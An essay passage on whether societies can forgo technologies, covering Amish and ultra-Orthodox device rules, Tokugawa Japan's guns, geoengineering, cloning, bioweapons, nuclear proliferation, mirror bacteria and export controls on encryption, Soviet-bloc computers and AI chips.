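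An individual who wanted such a phone could not have persuaded a company to make it. Suppose that adapting a handset and running a separate service costs $3 million, and that each customer brings in $50 of profit. The company needs 60,000 customers to break even. Parents who dislike the internet can't guarantee that number, but a committee can if its followers will buy only what it approves. The size of community required depends on how many members obey. A community with 60,000 phone buyers is large enough if everyone does, but it needs 600,000 if only one in ten does.

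The operators gave approved phones their own ranges of numbers and made calls between them cheap, so each family that joined gave its relatives a reason to join too. The numbers also made enforcement easier, because a school that admits only children from homes with approved phones can check the number a parent writes on the form. In 2022 Israel's communications minister tried to let customers keep these numbers when they switched to an ordinary phone. Rabbis fought the plan because a number would no longer have shown whether a phone was approved, and the next minister moved to scrap it. The committee can also block particular numbers, and critics have accused it of cutting off helplines for victims of abuse. Unlike people in an Amish district, who can vote on the rules they live under, the users of these phones have no vote on the committee.

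Many ultra-Orthodox Israelis carry an approved phone in public and keep a smartphone for private use. In official surveys, the share of ultra-Orthodox adults who use the internet rose from less than a third in the late 2000s to about two-thirds by the early 2020s. Some of this use is allowed, since many rabbis permit filtered access for work. But approved phones have been much more effective as an option for people who want a restricted device than as a way to keep the rest of the community off the internet.

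### Relying on an unrestricted economy

Both communities depend on industries they do not restrict. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly points out that the Amish do not mine the metal in their mowers, refine their kerosene, make their solar panels or train their doctors. If they had to do all this themselves, they would need large machines and dangerous factories, and they would no longer be Amish. They also refuse military service, so other Americans defend them. Most ultra-Orthodox men in Israel have also avoided conscription, under exemptions that the Supreme Court ruled against in 2024. The army that protects them relies on advanced technology.

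The Amish even use new inventions to avoid adopting others. Many plant corn genetically modified to resist the corn borer, an insect that eats through the stalks and makes them fall. Modern harvesters can gather fallen corn, but the Amish have to pick it up by hand. The modified corn lets them keep their old equipment and stay out of debt. They could choose it only because researchers elsewhere were free to develop it.

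Beyond dependence, Kelly objects that if everyone lived as the Amish do, there would be fewer inventions for anyone to choose from. Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, so a child who might have found a cure for cancer probably won't, which is a loss for outsiders too.

One reply is that every specialised community depends on others. A city doesn't grow its own wheat, and Kelly, who does without a laptop and television, admits that he benefits from people who use them. The Amish also aren't hypocrites for buying factory goods, because few of them think cars or electricity are wrong in themselves. These points answer the charge of inconsistency, but they don't make the Amish a model for the world, because if everyone lived as the Amish do, nobody would make the solar panels they buy.

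The objection is also weaker against the Amish procedure than against Amish rules. If every town voted on new devices, most would probably accept far more than the Amish do, and some would go on making steel and medicines. Kelly concedes that nobody has tried this. He thinks most people are good at trying new things but bad at giving them up as a group.

These communities are good evidence that people can choose which technologies to adopt and keep to their choices for a long time. The Amish have refused to own cars for about a century while their numbers have grown quickly, so refusing a technology need not ruin a community that others protect from its rivals. It helps that most members want the rules and that those who don't can leave. But neither community stopped anyone from inventing the car or the smartphone, and both judged these devices partly by watching how other people were affected.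 A community can try a device only after somebody has invented it, and such trials, like the trial and error that Thierer recommends, are safe only when mistakes can be reversed.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Kelly also looked for whole nations, religions and cultures that had refused a technology. He found about 40 official bans on particular technologies in the past 1,000 years and plotted how long each had lasted. More recent bans were shorter, and he concluded that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped". His method produces part of this trend, because he plotted only bans that had ended. A ban that began in 1950 could appear on a chart from 2010 only if it had lasted 60 years or less. One of his longest cases is Japan's ban on guns, which he believes lasted three centuries.

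Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story of Japan abandoning guns famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). By the usual account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied and improved them, and warlords were soon using them in large numbers. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book (1979), the Japanese abandoned guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979).

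Japanese historians reject the claim, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun* (2018). In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order villagers to hand in their weapons, including guns. But officials mainly cared about who could carry swords, which distinguished warriors from commoners, and they let villagers keep guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200.

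Villages controlled these guns closely. They registered the guns with the lord's officials, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. Enomoto traces Japan's present strict gun law instead to 1945, when the American-led occupation ordered the government to disarm the population.

Perrin was closer to the truth about making guns and using them in war. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, concentrated licensed gunmaking in a few places and paid some gunsmiths a salary whether or not they produced anything, to keep them from selling to the shoguns' rivals. The city of Sakai produced 3,883 guns in 1653, by one count, but only a small fraction of that by about 1700. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in the country, most of them old. Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder, long after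 European armies had changed to flintlocks.

The researcher Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the government deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, and that peace alone does not explain the decline. The salaries for idle gunsmiths support him, since the shoguns would hardly have paid them if they had not been worried about other buyers. But peace also made the policy much easier to maintain, because nobody was losing battles for lack of a better gun. Tokugawa Japan therefore seems to have kept the gun but forgone improvements to it for about two centuries.

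This restraint depended on peace at home and safety from foreign attack. Regional lords had to spend long periods in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. After a large revolt in 1637–38, the country had no serious civil war for more than 200 years. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not shoot at each other. The sea and strict limits on foreign trade kept outsiders at a distance, and no foreign power attempted an invasion.

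Both conditions were weakening before the American warships arrived in 1853. From the 1840s, villagers who were worried about masterless warriors and other outlaws began to see guns as weapons against people. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed Japanese officials, and some began to study Western gunnery. After 1853 the government rearmed. By the 1860s the shogunate and its rivals were both buying modern rifles from abroad, and in 1868 an army led by the regional domains of Satsuma and Chōshū defeated the shogun's forces.

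## Technologies that states and scientists have held back

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the essays on technological contingency, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, dropped or never built a technology that looked promising. The collection includes Japan's ban on firearms, which Enomoto's records contradict. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of the cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. People in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

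Maas argues that historians undercount such cases because unfinished projects leave few traces. That seems right, but the Japanese entry shows that each possible case needs checking.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The group has studied three cases in depth. The table gives the rough values from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

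| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition to experiments from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and reactions to accidents |
| Human challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Cautious ethics boards |

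Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. But most of the benefit would go to other countries. A large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Scientists published one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when the chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on the subject. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and opponents stopped both. Governments won't use the method without such experiments, but one argument against the experiments is that nobody has shown the method to be safe.

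Restraint on geoengineering is already weakening. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests, and Stardust, a start-up that wants to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed and current institutions as unfit to handle the trade-offs.

AI Impacts' companion study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), finds that countries with similar knowledge made opposite choices. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, and 94 per cent of voters rejected new ones in 2011. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, which the study attributes mainly to ever stricter safety rules. If nuclear plants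 replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour, Americans would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths, and gas has since replaced much of America's coal.

The rival explanation in Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* is that nuclear power never became much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries did. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* implies that regulation kept nuclear power expensive by limiting how many reactors companies built, and so how much practice they got at building them cheaply. France's choice shows that politics mattered, whichever explanation of the costs is right. But all these countries already had the technology, so the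 case is more about adoption than invention.

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have produced COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner. It spreads an estimated American loss of $10–22 trillion over 25 months, which values two months at $0.8–1.8 trillion. The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, although AI Impacts also says that preparation takes at least eight months. A bioethicist quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* doubts that the trials would have saved any time, because researchers still had to test the vaccines' safety in older people. The case is stronger evidence about the incentives of ethics boards, which get the blame for a volunteer's death but little credit for a vaccine that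 arrives early.

AI Impacts acknowledges the same weakness in all three studies. It is unsure whether anyone passed up a trillion dollars or closer to ten billion, because no single company or government could have collected most of the benefit.

### Refused, or not worth building?

When a technology is missing, it is hard to tell afterwards whether people refused it or it didn't work or make money. The early electric car is an example. In 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol ones, but petrol soon took over. Maas's essay attributes this to culture: buyers considered petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring.

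The rival explanation is that electric cars lost out because their batteries stored too little energy. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours. Even if an early engine wasted nine-tenths of that, the remaining 1,200 watt-hours were about fifty times what a kilogram of lead battery could store. Another selling point of electric cars was that they didn't need cranking by hand, but from 1912 electric starters gave petrol cars the same advantage.

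Battery vehicles survived where short range didn't matter. British dairies used them to deliver milk for much of the twentieth century, which suggests that batteries were a greater obstacle than taste. Taste still had some influence, since people who only wanted to drive around town could have paid for better batteries. But nobody decided that society should do without electric cars, so they don't belong on a list of refusals.

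### Human cloning and gene-edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then outlawed cloning human beings. The United States has no federal ban, although some states do, and the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning is not binding. Cloning a person would require donated eggs, a laboratory, and women willing to carry the embryos, so almost any country with fertility clinics could attempt it if the law allowed. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned child.

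Technical difficulty partly explains the absence of human cloning. Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018 after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers, and few doctors would accept such a failure rate in women. But companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, so customers exist where the law and public opinion allow cloning. The absence of human cloning therefore looks like a real refusal, though those who refuse give up little.

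Barnett and colleagues object that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. How much that matters depends on how soon they expected a cloned child. If the chance of someone cloning a child had been 10 per cent in each year since 1997, the chance of none by 2026 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would be 56 per cent. The absence of clones is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but hardly any against the lower one. If we count from the cloned monkeys of 2018 instead, the evidence against the higher rate is weaker, because the chance of none would be 43 per cent.

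Researchers have already violated the restrictions on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. Editing tools were cheap by then, and Chinese investigators said he used forged ethics papers to get past the controls on clinics. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime. Nobody has confirmed any other births from edited embryos.

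The punishment seems to have deterred imitators for a time, but in 2025 new companies entered the field. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million, and Manhattan Genomics started in New York. Both say they will study safety first. Since 2015, Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew the ban every year. Companies can also move abroad, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates.

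That looks more like delay than abandonment. There is little medical reason to hurry, since most couples who carry an inherited disease can test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Testing can't help parents who want to give a child traits that neither of them carries, and those parents may put more pressure on the rules.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members also can't enforce the ban by controlling a scarce material, because most of the germs occur in nature and the equipment that grows them also makes vaccines. Access to smallpox virus is restricted and some exports are controlled, but the main barrier to making these weapons is the ban itself.

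The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. With the payoffs used earlier for two strong rivals, an agreement holds only if inspectors catch more than two-thirds of violations. Under this treaty, the Soviet government could reasonably expect to escape detection for years.

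The United States kept to its 1969 decision to end its offensive biological weapons programme despite suspicions about the Soviet one, probably because it gave up little. Germs act slowly, may infect the attacker's own side, and add little to a nuclear arsenal. But the last point can't explain why most states without nuclear weapons have also abstained. Some wanted biological weapons, such as Iraq, which produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, but most apparently did not.

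AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no country now openly has a programme for these weapons, though the American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of secret ones. Most states seem to have abandoned the weapons, but nobody can be sure how many have just hidden them.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and his co-authors prefer nuclear weapons as the test case. The world failed to avoid inventing them in 1945, but most states have never acquired them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do, while estimates of how many could build one run as high as about 40. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. If ten succeeded (those of the nine present owners and South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs), 68 to 74 per cent did not.

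States limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide from visiting inspectors, and a reactor that makes plutonium is even harder to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return may use nuclear power.

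Restricting fissile material does not always stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because peaceful reactors also use and produce it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

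Pressure from an ally also helped, along with control of the material. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons, and had leverage because both depended on it for protection. An ally's weapons partly substitute for a country's own, so these cases fit the claim that restraint needs substitutes. Sweden fits less well, because it was neutral and still dropped a serious weapons project in the 1960s, though some Swedish officials may have counted on American help anyway.

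AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because imitators already have a design that they know works. It counts only the United States and France as having developed the bomb independently, though some of France's scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada. If that is right, nuclear controls succeeded fairly well at the harder task. AI Impacts also suggests that test bans helped limit the power of bombs, noting that the largest was exploded in 1961. This is weaker evidence, since accurate missiles gave armies less reason to want bigger bombs.

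### Mirror-image bacteria

Forgoing mirror-image bacteria would be a purer case of choosing not to invent something, because nobody has made one. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things almost exclusively use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them.

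In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned that immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might not work against a mirror organism. It could then cause fatal infections in many species and spread through the environment. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion that, without compelling evidence of safety, mirror organisms "should not be created". Some of the danger is extrapolated, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm it without making the organism. But the warning is more credible because several of the 38 had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

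According to Science Focus, making a mirror cell would require chemists to produce enough mirror parts and biologists to learn to build a working cell from scratch. Neither task is complete, though in 2026 researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

Scientists disagree about where to stop research toward mirror bacteria. The latest possible stopping point is just before creating the living bacterium. WHO reports that some would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins are other possible stopping points. Stopping earlier leaves a wider margin for error but would block more useful research. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, which makes them promising drugs, and a mirror ribosome might produce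 them cheaply. The main benefit of mirror bacteria would be making such drugs, but WHO thinks chemical synthesis could supply enough for medicine without them.

Official bodies have concentrated on the organism and mostly left the earlier steps open:

- UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.
- In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high. As UNU, the United Nations University, explains, the board wants a global forum to define red lines before replication becomes possible.
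- In July 2026 the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as its starting date.

Under the American policy, researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work could lose federal life-science money for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, and institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules. The policy also doesn't name the mirror ribosome, so officials may have to judge such projects one at a time. Private funders have partly filled the gap. According to ECOticias, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't support work aimed at mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025)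 suggests starting with such voluntary commitments, then regulating the key enabling technologies nationally or internationally. By October 2026 no binding global ban existed.

The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Some people might try later because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon, according to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. The report advises the United States to work with China from the start, since the materials are available worldwide and a bloc that excluded China might provoke a race.

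Nuclear controls have remained useful despite several defections, but a single defection on mirror bacteria could be disastrous. If five laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of making a mirror bacterium in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 20 years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) therefore sets the goal of preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating one.

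WHO says the ability to make mirror life is probably at least a decade away, so nobody is yet forgoing it in the strict sense. Scientists have agreed to hold back before any laboratory or company has much invested in going ahead.

### What would count against the determinists?

Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes is well supported. Germany could burn coal when it closed its reactors, couples can test embryos instead of editing them, chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and companies replaced CFCs. These cases also support Sandbrink and colleagues' advice to develop substitutes for risky technologies.

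If challenge trials really would have saved time, they are an exception, because nothing could replace the lost months. States that gave up biological weapons without having nuclear ones are another. A determinist can answer that no company could have collected most of the value of a faster vaccine, and that germs make poor weapons. Both answers are plausible but open to Drago's charge of circularity. Determinists can also explain an abstention by pointing to a substitute or, as with cloning, by saying that too little time has passed, so their claim is compatible with any outcome.

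A fair test would establish beforehand how much advantage a technology offers, whether it has substitutes and how long to wait for someone to build it. Suppose most independent experts agreed that a technology would give a decisive advantage within ten years and had no close substitute, and that at least five rival states could build it. If none had built it 50 years later, and inspections made secret programmes unlikely, that would be strong evidence against the determinists. No case on record meets all these conditions. AI Impacts says most of its evidence comes from global pauses of about 50 years, but its examples had substitutes, slow payoffs or benefits that nobody could collect.

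The limited spread of nuclear weapons refutes the stronger claim that every state able to gain a great military advantage will take it. The weaker claim, that somebody will, has not been refuted so far. Advocates of restraint should also accept mirror bacteria as a test of their view. These bacteria offer few benefits and face early, broad opposition, so if someone makes them anyway, it will be hard to argue that restraint can work for a technology with more to offer.

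The table lists conditions that accompany lasting restraint, based on the four cases and the lessons that Maas and AI Impacts propose. Because there are few cases and several conditions usually occur together, the table can't show how much each one contributes.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce prerequisite that inspectors can find | Fissile material for nuclear weapons | Biological weapons, which use common germs and equipment |
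| Little or slow gain for whoever defects | Human cloning; geoengineering by one country | The first atomic bombs |
| A substitute for the main benefit | Mirror molecules made by chemists; protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Challenge trials, if they would have saved time |
| No profitable product along the way | Nuclear-armed states' more exotic weapons, such as Teller's bomb | Gene editing, whose tools ordinary medicine also uses |
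| Objections from leading scientists before money and careers depend on the work | Mirror bacteria; geoengineering before 2006 | Nuclear weapons, where most objections came after the project began |
| Rules enforced by people who don't share the gains | Ethics boards; nuclear regulators | The Soviet biological programme, which the state ran itself |
| A memorable accident that leaves time to react | Chernobyl and Fukushima, for nuclear power | Mirror bacteria, where the first accident might be irreversible |
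| Tolerance for a few defections | Nuclear weapons | Mirror bacteria |

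## What controls on computing have achieved

Nuclear inspectors can monitor fissile material, which is scarce. Western governments have looked for an equivalent in computing three times. They restricted sales of computers to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and encryption software in the 1990s, and they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These technologies differ in how easily people can copy them and how many suppliers make them, and the controls have had very different results.

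### Encryption software

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 the State Department readily licensed mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which kept foreign customers to encryption that American intelligence could break. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that machine's speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years.

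Americans could use any encryption within the United States, so in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. It encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies each held half of a master key for every chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls. Each call carried a field of data that identified the chip, and a 16-bit checksum protected the field against tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random fields until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 tries and less than an hour. With a forged field, the call stayed encrypted but police could not decrypt it. Few people wanted a telephone whose keys the government held, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

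The export rules had already failed to contain a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in June 1991. People soon spread it abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program as a book, which the rules did not cover. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and rebuilt working software from them.

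Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. One of the ciphers in PGP came from Zurich, and a George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. British intelligence had invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics reinvented it within four years. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

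If a border control catches 99 per cent of attempts and 1,000 people each try to smuggle out a copy of a program, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. That copy can then be duplicated for everybody. If they each tried to smuggle out one computer chip instead, buyers abroad would get about ten chips.

US export rules slowed the adoption of strong encryption. The browser company Netscape offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else, and many Americans also took the weaker one because it was easier to get. For most of the 1990s, anyone willing to install strong encryption could get it, but ordinary foreign users didn't have it. The rules also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because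 programmers had never removed support for them.

### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies kept shared lists of goods that they would not sell to communist countries without special approval. Their committee, CoCom, restricted advanced computers until it closed in 1994.

The Soviet Union at first designed its own computers. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer by 1951. His later BESM-6, in production from 1968, ran at about a million operations a second, perhaps a third of the speed of the fastest American machine of 1964. But Soviet institutes designed several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and factories built few of each, including only 355 BESM-6s in nearly 20 years. IBM's System/360, which went on sale in 1964, was a single family whose small and large machines all ran the same software.

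Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government decided to work with its East European allies to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. The main attraction was software. IBM had published detailed manuals, and its programs were easy to copy, so the bloc could use years of IBM's work without paying for it. Lebedev and Viktor Glushkov, another leading designer, objected that a copy would always trail the original. They preferred a partnership with the British manufacturer ICL.

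The copies, known as Ryad computers, began arriving in 1972, and the bloc built about 15,000 of them. They brought usable machines to far more offices and factories than the earlier designs had, and a program written in Minsk could run in Sofia. But copying also meant that the ministry turned down Lebedev's plan for a successor to the BESM-6, the Ural family of computers ended, and many engineers who had designed their own machines now worked out how IBM's behaved. Original design survived mainly in defence, where Lebedev's former colleagues built the Elbrus computers.

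The lag between the originals and the copies stayed fairly steady. The first Ryad machines came about seven years after IBM delivered the originals. The Agat, a Soviet version of the Apple II, also took seven years, and the ES-1840, modelled on the IBM PC, took five. A country that starts copying each product at its launch and needs seven years to finish will stay seven years behind, however well it copies. If computers double in power every two years, the newest originals will be about 11 times (2^3.5) as powerful as its copies.

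The Elbrus line fell behind too, so copying can't fully explain the gap. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s had a lower top speed than the American Cray-1 of 1976. Both Soviet lines used domestic chips, which factories struggled to make reliably in large numbers. Planners rewarded volume over quality, and few civilian customers could switch suppliers. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that Soviet engineers could copy a chip's design but not the skill needed to manufacture it, which kept advancing in American and Japanese factories.

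CoCom probably widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing, but nobody can separate its effect from the faults of the planned economy. Soviet agents and Western smugglers still supplied many samples of Western hardware, along with some production equipment. In 1983 Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that was on its way east. A few samples were enough to copy a design but not to equip an industry, which also needed spare parts, pure chemicals and engineers to service the machines.

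### Who supplies an AI chip

The table follows an AI chip from design to use. It counts suppliers outside China and gives China's own position in late 2026.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 3: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Several firms, weaker for the most advanced chips |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1: ASML | Prototypes only |
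| Immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography | 2: ASML, Nikon | About five machines planned for 2026 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | No volume production |
| Advanced packaging | A handful, led by TSMC | Several firms |
| Data centres | Dozens of operators | Many operators |

Chip designers need specialised software because nobody can lay out or check tens of billions of transistors by hand. In May 2025 the United States stopped the three main companies from selling it to China, then lifted the ban in July during trade talks.

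Lithography machines print the design onto silicon with light. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explain that deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and that immersion models add a layer of water to focus it more sharply. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The smallest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

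k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the printing process. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine with an NA of 1.35 prints details of about 43 nanometres and an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 prints about 12. A chipmaker without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes its "7-nanometre" chips this way. The name refers to a generation of technology rather than to any measurement on the chip.

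An EUV machine costs about $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that take months to produce. The Dutch company ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips did not come until 2019. ASML relies on the German firm Carl Zeiss for its optics, which are a second chokepoint.

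TSMC, which grew out of the Taiwanese government's plan, makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, supplies each processor with data fast enough to keep it working, and packaging joins the two on one base. The finished chips go to data centres in many countries. Controls have been least effective at this end of the chain, where there are more suppliers.

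### Four years of changing rules

The United States put the Chinese electronics company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield calling the 2022 and 2023 rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips.

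Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Officials banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. A fixed limit also becomes stricter every year because Nvidia's chips keep getting faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines this trend alongside the export rules.

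In December 2025 President Trump reversed course and allowed sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for use at home, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Chips entering the country on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff.

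Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then limited imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies each got about 10,000 chips, while around 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

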